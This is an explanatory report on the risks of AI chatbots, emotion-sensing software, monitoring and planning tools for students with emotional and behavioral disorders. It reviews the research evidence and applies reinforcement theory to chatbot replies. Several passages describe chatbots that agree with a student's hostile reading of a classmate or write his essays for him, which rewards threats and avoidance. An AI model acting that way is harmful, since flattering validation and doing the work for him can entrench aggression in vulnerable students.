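# Risks and safeguards for AI tools used with students who have emotional and behavioral disorders

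## Who are these students, and which AI tools do they meet at school?

Emotional and behavioral disorders (EBD) is a broad professional term for lasting emotional or behavioral difficulties that seriously disrupt a student's schooling. It covers students who hit, threaten or run out of class, and students too anxious or depressed to take part. These students are among those whom American schools most often suspend, physically restrain or confine alone in a room. Some of them now talk to chatbots, work in front of software designed to detect their emotions, or have behavior plans that a teacher drafted with artificial intelligence (AI).

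Researchers have rarely studied the use of AI tools with students who have emotional and behavioral disorders. Most of the available numbers describe all students with disabilities, or teenagers in general, and it is easy to mistake them for numbers about this group.

### The legal category and the wider group

American special education rests on the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA), a law dating from 1975 that entitles eligible students aged 3 to 21 to a free and appropriate public education. A student qualifies through one of 13 disability categories. The one closest to EBD is emotional disturbance, which federal regulations define at 34 CFR 300.8(c)(4). Under the U.S. Department of Education's *Sec. 300.8 (c) (4)*, the student must have a condition with at least one of these characteristics:

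- an inability to learn that intellectual, sensory or health factors cannot explain
- an inability to form or keep satisfactory relationships with peers and teachers
- inappropriate behavior or feelings under normal circumstances
- a general and pervasive mood of unhappiness or depression
- a tendency to develop physical symptoms or fears connected with personal or school problems

A student with one of the five characteristics must also show it over a long period, to a marked degree, and in a way that harms educational performance. CASP, the California association of school psychologists, breaks the decision into steps for its members: identify a condition, connect it to a characteristic, then apply those three requirements. The regulation gives no number of months for "a long period" and no scale for "marked", so two competent teams can disagree about the same student. A few bad weeks after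 a death in the family would probably not count as a long period. A severely anxious student with excellent grades might not meet the educational performance requirement if the team counts only grades.

The definition ends by including schizophrenia and excluding students who are "socially maladjusted", unless they also have an emotional disturbance. This exclusion is the most disputed part. The regulation does not define social maladjustment, and schools tend to apply the term to students whose rule-breaking looks deliberate, such as a boy who fights and steals with his friends and seems untroubled by it. Critics object that the clause is circular, since a student who meets the main test qualifies whether or not he is also maladjusted. They add that it is hard to reconcile with the second characteristic in the definition, because a student who cannot keep a relationship with peers or teachers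 is socially maladjusted in the ordinary sense. Defenders reply that without some such limit, special education would take in every student with a long discipline record. The critics have the better case on the wording, but the phrase still matters because a team can cite it to turn a student away. That student may then lose both services and the limits that IDEA puts on removing students with disabilities from school.

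EBD also includes students outside this category. Schools serve some of them under another category, often "other health impairment", which includes attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Others have only a 504 plan, named after a section of the Rehabilitation Act, a civil rights law. A 504 plan provides accommodations, such as extra time or a quiet room for tests, but not the specially designed instruction of special education. Some students with EBD have no plan.

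Figures from North Dakota show how students can move between disability categories. In the state Department of Public Instruction's *Disrupted Learning*, the number of students with emotional disturbance fell from 1,380 in December 2019 to 1,322 in December 2023, while the number with other health impairment rose from 2,735 to 3,391. The first count alone understates EBD, but the combined total overstates it because not everyone in the second group has a behavioral difficulty.

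### How many there are, and how school goes for them

Schools served 8,194,424 students aged 3 to 21 under IDEA in 2024, according to The Advocacy Institute's *Number of IDEA-eligible Students Increases 3 Percent in 2024; Tops 8 Million*. Students with emotional disturbance made up 4% of the 7.5 million served in 2022–23, according to *Students With Disabilities* (2024) from NCES, the federal education statistics office. *What the Data Shows, What States Are Doing* (2026) from AESA, an association of regional education agencies, puts their number that year at about 327,000, down from about 365,000 in 2014–15. Their share of students served under IDEA fell from 7.1% in 2008–09 to 4.35% in 2023–24.

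Emotional difficulties probably did not become rarer over those years, since most other indicators of young people's mental health were getting worse. AESA suggests that schools now steer many students with anxiety, depression or moderate ADHD toward 504 plans, which cost less and involve less procedure. The timing is consistent with this, as the share of all public school students with only a 504 plan rose from about 1% in 2005–06 to about 4% in 2021–22. But these are national totals, and nobody tracked whether individual students moved from special education to 504 plans. The differences between states are better evidence that the count reflects school practice. In a U.S. Department of Education fact sheet for 2018–19, the share of students with disabilities classified as having emotional disturbance ranges from 1.65% in one state to 17.36% in another, and children's mental health does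 not vary tenfold between states. Anyone who tests an AI tool on "students with emotional disturbance" in two states is therefore likely to be testing it on somewhat different groups.

AESA, a secondary source that summarizes federal data, reports that schools suspend and expel students with emotional disturbance at three to four times the average rate for all students, the highest rate of any IDEA category. Education Week (2018) had earlier described these students as more likely than others in special education to face long-term suspension or expulsion.

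Figures for all disabilities combined are more reliable and less severe. Students with disabilities made up about 17% of public school enrollment in 2021–22 but 29% of the students who received an out-of-school suspension, according to Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Report Reveals Sharp Inequities For Students With IEPs, 504 Plans* (2025). A year later, just over 7% of students in special education had at least one out-of-school suspension of ten days or fewer, according to Geduld's calculation from federal data in *Suspensions for Students with Disabilities Are Far More Frequent in These States* (2025). The true figure is probably higher. Lawyers and parents in South Carolina told Geduld that schools there sometimes send a student home without recording a suspension, in some cases to avoid the legal protections that begin after ten days.

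Healio's *Children with cognitive, emotional disabilities more likely to be suspended, expelled* (2025) describes a study that found a much smaller gap, with children with emotional disabilities 28% more likely to report a suspension or expulsion. The study relied on children's own reports, and its "emotional disabilities" group is not the IDEA category. Its result therefore doesn't contradict the larger one, but the two figures can't be used interchangeably.

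The best figures on these students are for school leaving, because the federal government publishes them by disability category. NCES (2023) counted 39,958 students aged 14 to 21 with emotional disturbance who left school in 2021–22.

| How students left school, 2021–22 | Emotional disturbance | All IDEA categories |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diploma | 63.5% | 73.9% |
| Alternative certificate | 5.7% | 9.8% |
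| Dropped out | 29.9% | 15.2% |

No other disability category had a higher dropout share than emotional disturbance. Intellectual disability, multiple disabilities and the very small deaf-blindness category had lower diploma rates, but in each, a quarter or more of the students received an alternative certificate. Students with emotional disturbance who don't earn a diploma mostly drop out. Their results had been slightly better the year before, when 65.4% earned a diploma and 27.8% dropped out. These are shares of the students who left in a given year, excluding those who moved to another district or returned to regular education, so they are not the same measure as the four-year graduation rates that high schools publish. The diploma share across all disability categories has since risen slightly, to 75.8% in 2022–23, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *2025 Annual Report to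 Congress on the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act* (2025).

### Sam, and the vocabulary of behavior

Sam is a fictional 12-year-old student who qualifies for special education under emotional disturbance. When a teacher gives him a long essay to write, he threatens the people around him and tears up the paper. The teacher usually sends him to the office, and he does not write the essay.

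Like every student in special education, Sam has an individualized education program (IEP), a binding written plan that sets out his goals and services. A team that includes school staff and his parents writes it. The Congressional Research Service's *IDEA, Part B* describes the IEP as how a school district provides the education the law promises. Sam's IEP might set a goal for writing, provide weekly counseling, and let him type instead of writing by hand.

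The IEP alone does not explain the torn paper. For that, specialists ask what the behavior gets for the student, and they call the answer its function. There are four common ones:

- attention from other people
- escape from a task or situation
- an object or activity that the student wants
- a sensation, such as the feeling that rocking produces

Behaviors that look the same can serve different functions. One student might tear up paper because the class laughs, while another does it because an aide then brings out a tablet to calm him down.

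Reinforcement is any consequence that makes the behavior before it more likely to recur, whatever the adult intended. Sam's teacher means the trip to the office as a punishment, but if Sam threatens people more often afterwards, the trip is reinforcing the threats because it takes the essay away. A suspension can work the same way, and it takes schoolwork away for longer. This is probably the least intuitive idea in the field, and adults who are kind, tired or frightened very often reinforce behavior they want to stop.

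To find the function, the school carries out a functional behavioral assessment (FBA). A school psychologist or behavior specialist first describes the behavior in words two observers could agree on, such as "tears up paper or says he will hurt someone" rather than "is defiant". The specialist then reads the records, interviews Sam and the adults who know him, and watches him in class, noting what happens just before and just after the behavior each time. Sam's behavior follows long writing tasks and is followed by relief from them, so the specialist concludes that it gets him out of the work. Because this is an inference from a pattern, a careful assessor may check it by giving him short and long tasks on different days and comparing what happens. The finding also doesn't explain why Sam wants to avoid writing. He may find spelling very hard, or dread having other people read what he wrote.

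The FBA leads to a behavior intervention plan (BIP), which should make the behavior less necessary, teach Sam a better alternative, and set out how adults will respond. The teacher might break the essay into short pieces. An aide might teach Sam to ask for a break or for help, and staff would grant the request quickly so that asking works better than threatening. When he does threaten someone, the adults keep everybody safe, stay calm, and later bring him back to a small part of the task, so that threatening no longer gets him out of it. The plan depends on implementation fidelity, the degree to which staff carry it out as written. If a substitute teacher responds to Sam's threats every Thursday by sending him to the office, he learns that threats still get him out of work on that day.

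Adults sometimes use restraint or seclusion when a student's behavior becomes dangerous, or when they believe it has. Restraint means restricting a student's movement by physical force or with a device, for example by pinning his arms or strapping him into a chair. Seclusion means confining a student alone in a space that he is prevented from leaving. Sam is secluded if he is alone in a "calming room" and an adult holds the door shut, but not if he goes to a quiet corner that he is free to leave.

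### Four kinds of AI tool

AI products change quickly and their marketing names are of little help, so it is more useful to sort them by their inputs, their outputs, and who acts on those outputs.

| Kind of tool | What it takes in | What it puts out | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and tutors | What the student types or says, sometimes with schoolwork or earlier conversations | Answers, hints, feedback, encouragement | The student, often with no adult watching |
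| Emotion sensing and outburst prediction | Face, voice, wording or body signals such as heart rate; sometimes past incident records | A label such as "frustrated", or a risk score | A teacher or aide, or the software itself if it changes the task automatically |
| Monitoring of accounts and devices | Searches, messages, documents and browsing on school accounts or devices | An alert or a blocked page | A school administrator or counselor, and in some systems outside reviewers or police |
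| Planning tools for staff | Staff notes, incident records, assessment results | A draft IEP goal, FBA summary or BIP | The staff who edit and approve the draft, then every adult who follows it |

Most current chatbots run on large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text to produce plausible continuations of a conversation. Sam might open one on his school laptop when the essay assignment appears and ask it for a first sentence or the entire essay. He might also tell it that he hates his teacher. Unless somebody has supplied his BIP, the chatbot has only what he types, with no information about why he avoids writing or what the adults have agreed to do about it.

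Emotion-sensing software works from outward signs such as faces, voices or heart rates. Developers typically collect and label recordings of these signs, then train a model to match new signals to the labels. Prediction tools look for signals or circumstances that tended to come before earlier incidents, and estimate how likely another one is in the next few minutes or days. Such a tool might warn an aide as Sam's heart rate climbs. "Emotionally responsive AI" covers this software and also any chatbot that replies in ways meant to affect the user's feelings, so it includes tools from the first two rows of the table.

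Monitoring differs from both because the student does not choose to use it and may forget it is there. Suppose Sam types "I'm going to kill him" into a shared document. The system can match the words to a category such as violence and send an alert, but the person who opens it cannot tell from the alert whether Sam was angry, joking or writing a story. A handoff is the transfer of an alert or a conversation from the software to a named adult, and its quality depends heavily on whether that adult knows the student.

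Sam may never see a planning tool. A school psychologist pastes in observation notes and receives a draft plan a minute later. But this tool could affect more of his day than the other three kinds, because an error missed in editing becomes an instruction to all his teachers. One product can also do several of these jobs, as when a tutoring program warns the teacher about a student's mood, and then it makes sense to judge each function separately.

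### How many students use them

The most useful survey comes from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on digital rights. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) draws on the center's online poll of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, conducted between June and August 2025, according to K-12 Dive. Among students with an IEP or 504 plan, 73% had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, compared with 63% of students without one. The gap was wider for students who had such conversations at least once a week, at 50% compared with 30%.

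Students with a plan used AI more and also worried about it more. Laird and colleagues found that 39% of them feared that an AI tool would treat them unfairly, compared with 25% of other students, and 57% felt that using AI in class made them less connected to their teacher, compared with 46% of other students. Frequent use is therefore a poor indicator of trust, and it does not show benefit either, since a student may turn to a chatbot often because nobody else is available.

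Students use AI for more than schoolwork. In the survey, 42% of all students, with and without disabilities, said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in the past school year, and 42% said that they or a friend had used it as a friend or companion. Because these figures include friends' use, they are higher than the share of students who used AI in these ways themselves. Among students who had personal conversations with AI, 31% did so on a device, tool or program provided by their school, so it is hard for schools to treat these conversations as purely a matter for home.

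Adults are using AI more too, and 57% of the special education teachers in the survey had used it to help with IEPs or 504 plans. Laird and colleagues describe monitoring of student activity as ubiquitous.

None of these figures measures AI use specifically among students with EBD. The 394 students with a plan had all kinds of disabilities, and some had only a 504 plan. If emotional disturbance were as common among them as among students served under IDEA, the group would include about 17 such students, too few for a separate estimate. A survey of high school students also leaves out those who have dropped out and Sam, who is too young. The only figure for his age is rougher and comes from the center's survey of parents with children in grades 6 to 12, 70% of whom said their child had used AI. All these answers date from the summer of 2025, and use has very likely risen since.

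## Is there evidence that AI tools help them?

Jordan, a chatbot tested in a small pilot in Dayton, Ohio, is probably the closest American example of one built for students like these. Students at the Alternative School at Jackson Center talked with it regularly for a few weeks in the 2025–26 school year, according to NPR's *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (2026). The district planned the school for students in grades 7 to 12 with three or more suspensions, according to WYSO's *'No more suspensions.' Dayton Public Schools plans to create alternative school* (2025). The local broadcaster WHIO reports that the school also takes students who need more social and emotional support, and that the superintendent, David Lawrence, describes its purpose as rehabilitation.

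The chatbot Jordan plays a troubled peer. One of its messages to students read, "I'm not failing. I just don't care. You ever feel like that?" It asks students for advice rather than asking how they feel, then grades their replies for engagement and authenticity. District leaders wanted to see whether this would get students to open up about their emotions and their lives outside school, which could help the school's therapists and staff. Administrators said they had told students and families that school employees, an outside evaluator and staff of the vendor, SchoolAI, could view the chat logs.

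K, a sophomore who spent part of the year at the school, told NPR that Jordan was "a little whiner" and sometimes frustrating, but also relatable. "I built a little relationship with him," he said. He said that answering Jordan every morning helped him work on his own problems. At home, where he had nobody to talk to, he began to put himself in Jordan's place and talk to himself. He said this had helped ever since.

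The strongest argument for such a tool starts from K's account. After years of adults asking about his behavior, a student may refuse to answer more questions about his feelings. Giving advice is easier because it makes him the competent person in the conversation. He can practice every day with a partner that doesn't get tired or angry, and if K is right about himself, he can keep using the skill without the laptop.

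But K is one student, and NPR does not say that he or anyone else in the pilot had EBD. A record of suspensions makes EBD more likely but does not establish it. The grading is also a weak point because nobody has a reliable way to score authenticity in a typed message. A student who wants a good grade can learn which confessions earn one, so the grading may reinforce dramatic answers whether or not they are true.

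Dayton paid SchoolAI $72,600 that year for several AI tools, including Jordan, and renewed the contract for $78,650. Lawrence defended trying AI with vulnerable students by saying that educators must adapt to changing times, and predicted that history would call the district "cutting-edge, innovative and ahead of the curve." Mike Kentz, the consultant who helped both design and evaluate the pilot, thought the chat logs and the feedback from students and staff were positive enough to justify more testing, but not a district-wide rollout. Whenever he tried to measure success concretely, he said, "I can only get as far as perception." Fights, absences and suspensions, which schools already count, would be better measures, but a few weeks with a small group would probably not have been enough to show a change in them.

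### Large effects, few students with EBD

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the most favorable estimate, in *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities*. They pooled 16 studies and found an average effect of g = 1.263 (95% confidence interval 0.950 to 1.576). Hedges' g is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. Taken at face value, this effect would put the average student who used AI above roughly 90% of those who did not.

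School programs of any kind rarely achieve that, and the studies' designs probably explain much of it. Only one of the 16 studies assigned participants at random. Four had no comparison group, so any improvement from growing older, taking the same test twice or recovering from a bad month counted as an effect of the AI. Park and colleagues judged the studies by the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, a federal program that rates education research. Ten failed and six passed with reservations. Only one study reported training the people who delivered the program, and only one reported checking whether the program was delivered as intended.

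The effects also varied widely by outcome. They averaged 1.99 for learning and 0.43 for social skills, which are closer to what many students with EBD need. The one randomized trial, by Voss and colleagues, tested smart glasses that gave autistic children cues about other people's facial expressions.

Of the 837 participants across the studies, 30 had behavioral disorders. All 30 were primary school students in one study by Fattah, and only half of them received the intervention. The effect on their behavior was large (1.31) but imprecise, with an interval from 0.54 to 2.08. Park and colleagues report that Fattah mentioned applying an "AI strategy" but did not describe the system. Fattah also left out the length and number of sessions, so no school could repeat the intervention. A broader count would add 65 high school students with "psychological disorders" from a study by Jiang and Yang.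 In that study, 32 students used a fitness app and a mental health chatbot for eight weeks, and the other 33 were a control group. Adding them brings the total to 95, or 11% of participants, but the study was among the ten that failed the quality standards.

The review may leave out relevant evidence because Park and colleagues excluded single-case studies, in which researchers measure one student's behavior repeatedly with and without an intervention. Such studies are common in special education and suit a small, varied population.

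Randomized trials are more trustworthy. *AI-Driven Interventions for Neurocognitive, Self-Regulation, and Adaptive Skill Development* (Mitsea, Drigas and Skianis, 2026) reviewed 24 of them, involving children and adults with ADHD, autism, learning disorders, mild intellectual disability, motor coordination problems or mild cognitive impairment. The review excluded psychiatric disorders such as depression and anxiety, and none of its groups consisted of people with EBD. Some of the children with ADHD very likely had serious behavior problems too, but the review does not report how many.

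The trials differed too much to pool, so Mitsea and colleagues report ranges. In Cohen's d (interpreted much like g), the effects were 0.62 to 0.83 for emotional regulation, 0.60 to 0.83 for impulse control and 0.48 to 0.93 for inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a response. Some of these results come from adults. The 0.83 for impulse control, for example, is from Jang and colleagues' four-week trial of a therapy chatbot for adults with ADHD.

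The comparison groups ranged from people on a waiting list to people receiving conventional therapy. Better results than a waiting list show only that the tool, or the attention that came with it, was better than nothing. Results against stronger comparisons were mixed. Miao and colleagues found that reading with a chatbot improved emotional control in children with ADHD as much as reading with a social worker did. Selaskowski and colleagues found that inattention fell in adults with ADHD whether they used a chatbot or an ordinary educational app. In a trial by Zhu and colleagues, exercise with a human instructor improved mental flexibility more than exercise guided by AI.

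These samples don't represent students with EBD, and Mitsea and colleagues warn against carrying results from one diagnosis to another. Short practice, immediate feedback, and tasks that get harder only as the student improves may still work for students with EBD. If Sam tears up essays because he finds spelling very hard, a program that helps students with dyslexia might remove part of his reason for doing it. But the benefit is much less likely to be the same size, because Sam may close the laptop to get out of the work, just as he tears up the paper. Practice at reading faces may help an autistic child, but it does little for a student who already reads the teacher's face well and wants to avoid the essay.

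Evidence on safety is also limited. None of the 24 trials reported a serious adverse event caused by the intervention, but most did not monitor systematically for harm, and Mitsea and colleagues draw no conclusion about safety.

### Games that respond to heart rate

Better evidence on young people with serious anger comes from biofeedback games, an older technology in which a sensor measures the player's heart rate or breathing and the game responds to it. These games are not generative AI. They don't converse or write text, and their central rule can be as simple as a heart-rate threshold.

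RAGE-Control, developed at Boston Children's Hospital, is a space shooting game. If the player's heart rate rises more than seven beats a minute above its resting level, the spaceship fires blanks until the player calms down. *A “Proof of Concept” Randomized Controlled Trial of a Video Game* (Ducharme, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) tested it with 40 psychiatric outpatients aged 10 to 17 who had serious problems with anger. The main diagnosis for 23 of them was oppositional defiant disorder, a lasting pattern of angry and defiant behavior. Many of these patients would probably count as having EBD, although the trial did not record special education status.

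The trial offered everyone ten weekly sessions of anger control therapy. After learning or practicing calming skills with a therapist, half the patients played the real game and half played a sham version that looked the same but did not respond to their heart rate. Patients, families and clinicians did not know which version each patient played. This is an unusually strict comparison because both groups worked with a therapist and played an enjoyable computer game.

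Self-reported anger, the main outcome, fell by about the same amount in both groups. But parents' ratings of aggression fell by a median of 8 points with the real game, compared with 0 with the sham, and their ratings of oppositional behavior fell by 7 points, compared with 0. Ducharme and colleagues suggest that the game taught patients to control how they expressed anger without making them less angry. That would still be valuable in a classroom, because students are suspended or restrained for how they behave.

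There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The sham group began with a median aggression score of 5, compared with 18 in the other group, so the sham group had less room to improve. Five patients in the sham group left treatment early, as did one in the other group. Follow-up ended two weeks after treatment, and nobody systematically recorded side effects. The hospital owned the technology, and several of the researchers had equity in a company that develops such products.

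RAGE-Control later became Mightier, a commercial tablet game with a heart-rate armband. In *Biofeedback-based Digital Games and Well-being in Childhood*, Darabi, Silber and colleagues (2025) reviewed 16 studies of such games and judged seven sound enough to generalize from. Alyssa Peechatka, one of the reviewers, also co-wrote the RAGE-Control trial paper and had declared equity in the same company. The studies below, all from that review, are the most useful for comparison.

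| Game | Who played | Type of study | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| emWave | 31 students aged 8–13 in special education classrooms | Controlled, not randomized | Less off-task behavior (d = 0.99); no significant change in on-task behavior |
| Dojo | 37 adolescents in residential care | Randomized, added to usual care | Less anxiety; less problem behavior by their own account but not by their mentors' |
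| Dojo | 138 students aged 11–15 at school | Randomized | Almost no effect on anxiety (d = 0.08) |
| Mightier | 72 girls aged 7–12 at a camp | Randomized | Better emotion regulation; no significant change in a broader measure of behavior and feelings |
| Mightier | 1,045 users aged 3–19 | No control group | Small improvement in emotion regulation (r = 0.10) |

Adults and young people often disagreed about what had changed, so a study that relies on reports from only one group could easily reach the wrong conclusion. In the RAGE-Control trial, the adults saw better behavior, but the patients reported no extra reduction in anger. In residential care, the adolescents thought their behavior had improved, but the adults working with them saw no significant change.

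The effect can also shrink when the comparison group plays a game too. *The Effectiveness of Serious Games in Alleviating Anxiety* pooled three studies that compared biofeedback games with ordinary video games for anxious children, and found that biofeedback had a small advantage of 0.23 standard deviations. Timing would also matter if schools adopted these games. The patients in Boston played at the end of a scheduled session. If an aide gives Sam a tablet game to calm him after he threatens someone, he gets out of writing his essay and gets to play, so he may start making threats more often.

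### Research on students in general

Studies of students without disabilities fill little of this gap. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), covered 818 papers and found only 20 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested a tool for students in an American school. The review described AI's effects on students' emotional and social development as largely unexamined.

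The field is growing fast, and a November 2026 update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues raised the count to 52 strong papers, five of which tested tools for students in American schools. The update's evidence on well-being comes from college students. In a six-week trial by Cachia and colleagues, a generative AI app improved resilience and social connection but had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. Chan and colleagues had university students discuss personal dilemmas with AI companions for two weeks, and the students became more socially confident than a group that kept a journal. These results give Dayton's idea some support, but the participants were older and had not been selected for behavioral difficulties.

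One study in the original Stanford review is directly relevant to Kentz's problem. Kreijkes and colleagues had 344 students aged 14 and 15 in England study texts with a chatbot, with traditional notes, or with both. The students preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, but they learned least when they used it without taking notes. Walker and colleagues found the same gap in several newer studies, where students enjoyed the AI tool more but learned no more from it. So K's favorable account of Jordan is useful, but it can't show whether Jordan works.

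*Decoding Social Cues* (Urrutia, Valderrama and colleagues, 2026) found 18 studies of AI and emotional skills in school-age children. Most of them examined how well a machine recognized emotions, which does not show that students learned to manage their emotions. The review also excluded children with clinical diagnoses.

### Staff shortages and waiting lists

Supporters of these tools can accept all of this and still argue that the tools should be compared with no help at all. Darabi and colleagues report that only about half of American children with a diagnosed mental health disorder receive treatment, and that weekly therapy usually costs $100 to $200 a session. Some rural communities have only one provider. The researchers propose studying biofeedback games as a stopgap for families on waiting lists.

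Schools are under similar pressure. Strategic Data Project's *From Budget Cuts to Breakthroughs* (2025) describes Henderson Bay, an alternative high school in Washington State with 120 students and an above-average share of students with disabilities. Its graduation rate had historically been below 40%, and it began an AI pilot while its district faced a $12.5 million shortfall. Even a tool that helps only a little could be worth having in such a school if it costs little and does no harm.

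But a school that is short of staff also has fewer people to notice harm. The games with the best results did not replace staff. Patients in the RAGE-Control trial played during hour-long weekly sessions with a licensed social worker, and a trained research assistant sat with the players of Dojo. Jordan also depends on staff, because a therapist can use a student's disclosure only after reading it. If 20 students chat every morning and each log takes two minutes to read, someone needs 40 minutes a day before helping any student. If nobody has that time, the school may collect disclosures of abuse or suicidal thoughts that no adult sees.

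A more cautious use of AI under the same pressure is to give it to the adults. *How a School Uses AI to Address Student Behavior Problems* (Langreo, 2026) describes a behavior intervention team in Holmen, Wisconsin, that is experimenting with a custom assistant built on Google's Gemini. Staff use it to brainstorm support for students and to match their ideas to the district's own playbook. This puts a professional between the software and the student, but the professional's skill still matters. Walker and colleagues describe a trial in Türkiye by Sungu and colleagues in which giving secondary teachers a broad AI tool lowered their students' motivation, and lowered test scores among students of the weaker teachers. Those teachers mostly used it to generate materials and revised them little. By contrast, in an earlier American trial by Wang and colleagues, specific, expert-like suggestions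 during math tutoring helped the students of less experienced tutors most. Narrow advice on a well-understood task may therefore be a safer way to stretch scarce staff than a general assistant, although neither trial concerned behavior or students with EBD.

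## How can a chatbot's replies make challenging behavior worse?

When a student types a threat, the chatbot's reply is a consequence, just as a trip to the office is, and it can make the next threat more or less likely. The reply can do harm in at least three ways: by rewarding the behavior, confirming the student's belief that somebody meant to hurt him, or prolonging an argument when he needs quiet.

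Researchers have observed only one part of this process with AI, in experiments where agreeable chatbots left adults more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up after a conflict. The rest is inferred from behavioral research on animals and people, a small part of which involved students with EBD. No published experiment appears to have measured whether a chatbot's replies change how often these students threaten or hit people.

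### Accidental reinforcement

Suppose three students each have an essay to write, and each tells a chatbot that they are going to hurt somebody. The chatbot sends all three the same reply, which expresses sympathy, suggests leaving the essay for now, and asks what is going on.

Sam threatens people to get out of writing, so when the chatbot suggests he leave the essay, his threat has worked and he is more likely to make another. A second student doesn't care much about the essay but wants attention, and he gets an instant, concerned reply every time he types. A third has just had bad news from home and can't concentrate. She wasn't using the threat to get anything, and a few minutes away from the essay may calm her, although if this happens often she may learn that threats bring relief. An adult who read the three conversations would see the same sympathetic replies in each and could not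 tell from them which student would make more threats next week.

The matching law puts rough numbers on this. Richard Herrnstein formulated it in 1961 after watching pigeons peck two keys that delivered food at different rates, and Reed and Kaplan (2011), in *Matching Law Tutorial for Practitioners*, explain how to apply it to clients and students. When two behaviors compete for rewards, each behavior's share of the total tends to match its share of the rewards:

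B1/(B1 + B2) = R1/(R1 + R2)

B1 and B2 are how often the person uses each behavior, and R1 and R2 are how often each behavior gets them what they want. For Sam, B1 is threats and B2 is polite requests. If 8 threats and 2 polite requests have won him a break, the right-hand side is 8/(8 + 2), or 0.8, so we would expect threats to become about 80% of his attempts to get a break. Polite requests that no adult notices add nothing to R2, however many he makes.

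The matching law holds up reasonably well outside the laboratory. In *An application of the matching law to severe problem behavior*, Borrero and Vollmer (2002) found that problem behavior roughly matched its share of the rewards for every participant. In the experiment reported in *Concurrent Reinforcement Schedules for Problem Behavior* (2010), Borrero, Vollmer and colleagues varied the rewards that children with developmental disabilities received for problem behavior and for appropriate behavior, and the children's behavior changed with them. They also warned that the equation is hard to use in a clinic, because it isn't always clear which response produced the reward and behavior may never settle into a steady pattern.

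Reed and Kaplan describe a study in which Neef and colleagues gave three students in special education for emotional disturbance and behavior disorders a choice between two stacks of math problems. When both stacks earned the same kind of reward at different rates, the students divided their work about as the matching law predicts. When one stack earned nickels and the other earned classroom program money, all three did more of the nickel problems than the rates alone could explain.

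Researchers allow for such preferences with a more flexible version of the equation:

log(B1/B2) = a × log(R1/R2) + log b

Here *a* is how sensitive the person is to the difference in rewards, and *b* is any bias toward one option for other reasons. In perfect matching, both equal 1. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* reports that *a* is typically about 0.8 in animal experiments, which would lower Sam's predicted share of threats from 80% to about 75%. Bias could raise it again, because a threat takes two seconds to type and gets a fast response, while a polite request takes more effort and may have to wait. In a later study, Neef and colleagues found that students differed in how much they cared about delay, effort and the quality of the reward, so nobody can assume that Sam will prefer the slower, polite request because it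 leads to a better break.

Even 80% could be too low. Matching leads to a stable mix of threats and requests only if both work equally often per attempt. If almost every threat works and hardly any request does, no mix satisfies the equation, and Sam will probably drift toward threatening every time.

A chatbot can reward threats or polite requests. Suppose the staff carry out Sam's BIP well, so that threats no longer get him a break and seven polite requests a week succeed. If the chatbot lets him out of the essay after three angry messages, perhaps by writing it for him, the predicted share of threats is 3/10 instead of zero. But a chatbot could also help. If 8 threats still work but a well-designed chatbot grants 8 polite requests on top of the 2 that adults grant, the predicted share of threats falls to 8/18, or 44%. Software may answer polite requests faster and more reliably than a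 teacher with 25 other students.

A chatbot can be warm without encouraging threats. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* explains that a reward maintains a behavior only if it is more likely after that behavior than at other times. Rewards that arrive equally often whatever the person does can even suppress the behavior. A chatbot that is equally warm in every reply therefore gives a student who wants attention no reason to threaten anyone. Chatbots encourage threats when they give them longer, warmer or more interesting replies than ordinary messages, or when they let a student use threats to get out of writing an essay.

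### When the reward stops

Adults who discover that they have been rewarding threats will want to stop. Behavior analysts call ending the reward extinction. The behavior sometimes surges before it fades, as when somebody repeatedly jabs an elevator button that has stopped working. During this surge, called an extinction burst, Sam might threaten people five times in one morning, or throw a chair because tearing up paper no longer gets a result.

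Dorothea Lerman and Brian Iwata examined 113 sets of treatment data in 1995 and found a burst, an initial increase in the behavior, in about a quarter of them. Bursts occurred in 36% of cases when extinction was the only treatment, but in 12% when therapists combined it with something else, such as rewarding a better alternative. This is one reason a BIP should teach Sam to ask for a break before adults stop giving him breaks for threats, or at the same time.

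The worst response to a burst is to hold out for a while and then give in, because this rewards the most extreme behavior so far. Chatbots seem prone to this because the same message can produce different replies, and Sam can reword it, send it again or open a new conversation. If five attempts to get the essay written fail and the sixth and angriest succeeds, he learns to keep going and get angrier. Behavior that is rewarded only occasionally is also harder to extinguish than behavior that used to be rewarded every time.

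A school could trigger an extinction burst without knowing it. Suppose the chatbot has been writing Sam's essays since September, and in January the vendor updates it to refuse. Sam suddenly loses his usual way of avoiding writing, and he may lash out at the student at the next desk. Staff who don't know about the update may conclude that his behavior intervention plan (BIP) has stopped working. If they know the date of the change, they can offer him shorter tasks and extra help that week.

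All of this is a fairly safe inference from behavioral science, since reinforcement doesn't depend on who or what delivers the reward, but the size of the effect is unknown. A chatbot's replies may matter little to a student who cares mainly about what his classmates think.

### Hostile attribution and a chatbot that agrees

A classmate knocks Sam's binder off his desk while squeezing past. Sam has to decide whether the boy meant it, and children who are often aggressive are more likely than others to decide that he did. This tendency is called hostile attribution bias, and the psychologist Kenneth Dodge and his colleagues have studied it for decades. In an experiment Dodge published in 1980, boys believed that another boy had spoiled a puzzle they were working on. Aggressive and nonaggressive boys reacted in much the same way when the other boy's intention was clear, whether hostile or innocent,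 but when it was unclear, the aggressive boys reacted as if he had meant harm.

In Dodge's account, a reaction builds up in steps. Sam notices the binder on the floor, interprets it as an attack, decides to get even, thinks of ways to do it, and picks one. A chatbot usually comes in after the second step, when Sam types that the boy did it on purpose and asks how to get him back. The chatbot has only Sam's side of the story. If it replies that the boy was disrespectful and Sam has every right to be furious, Sam's guess seems to him like a confirmed fact, and getting even seems fair.

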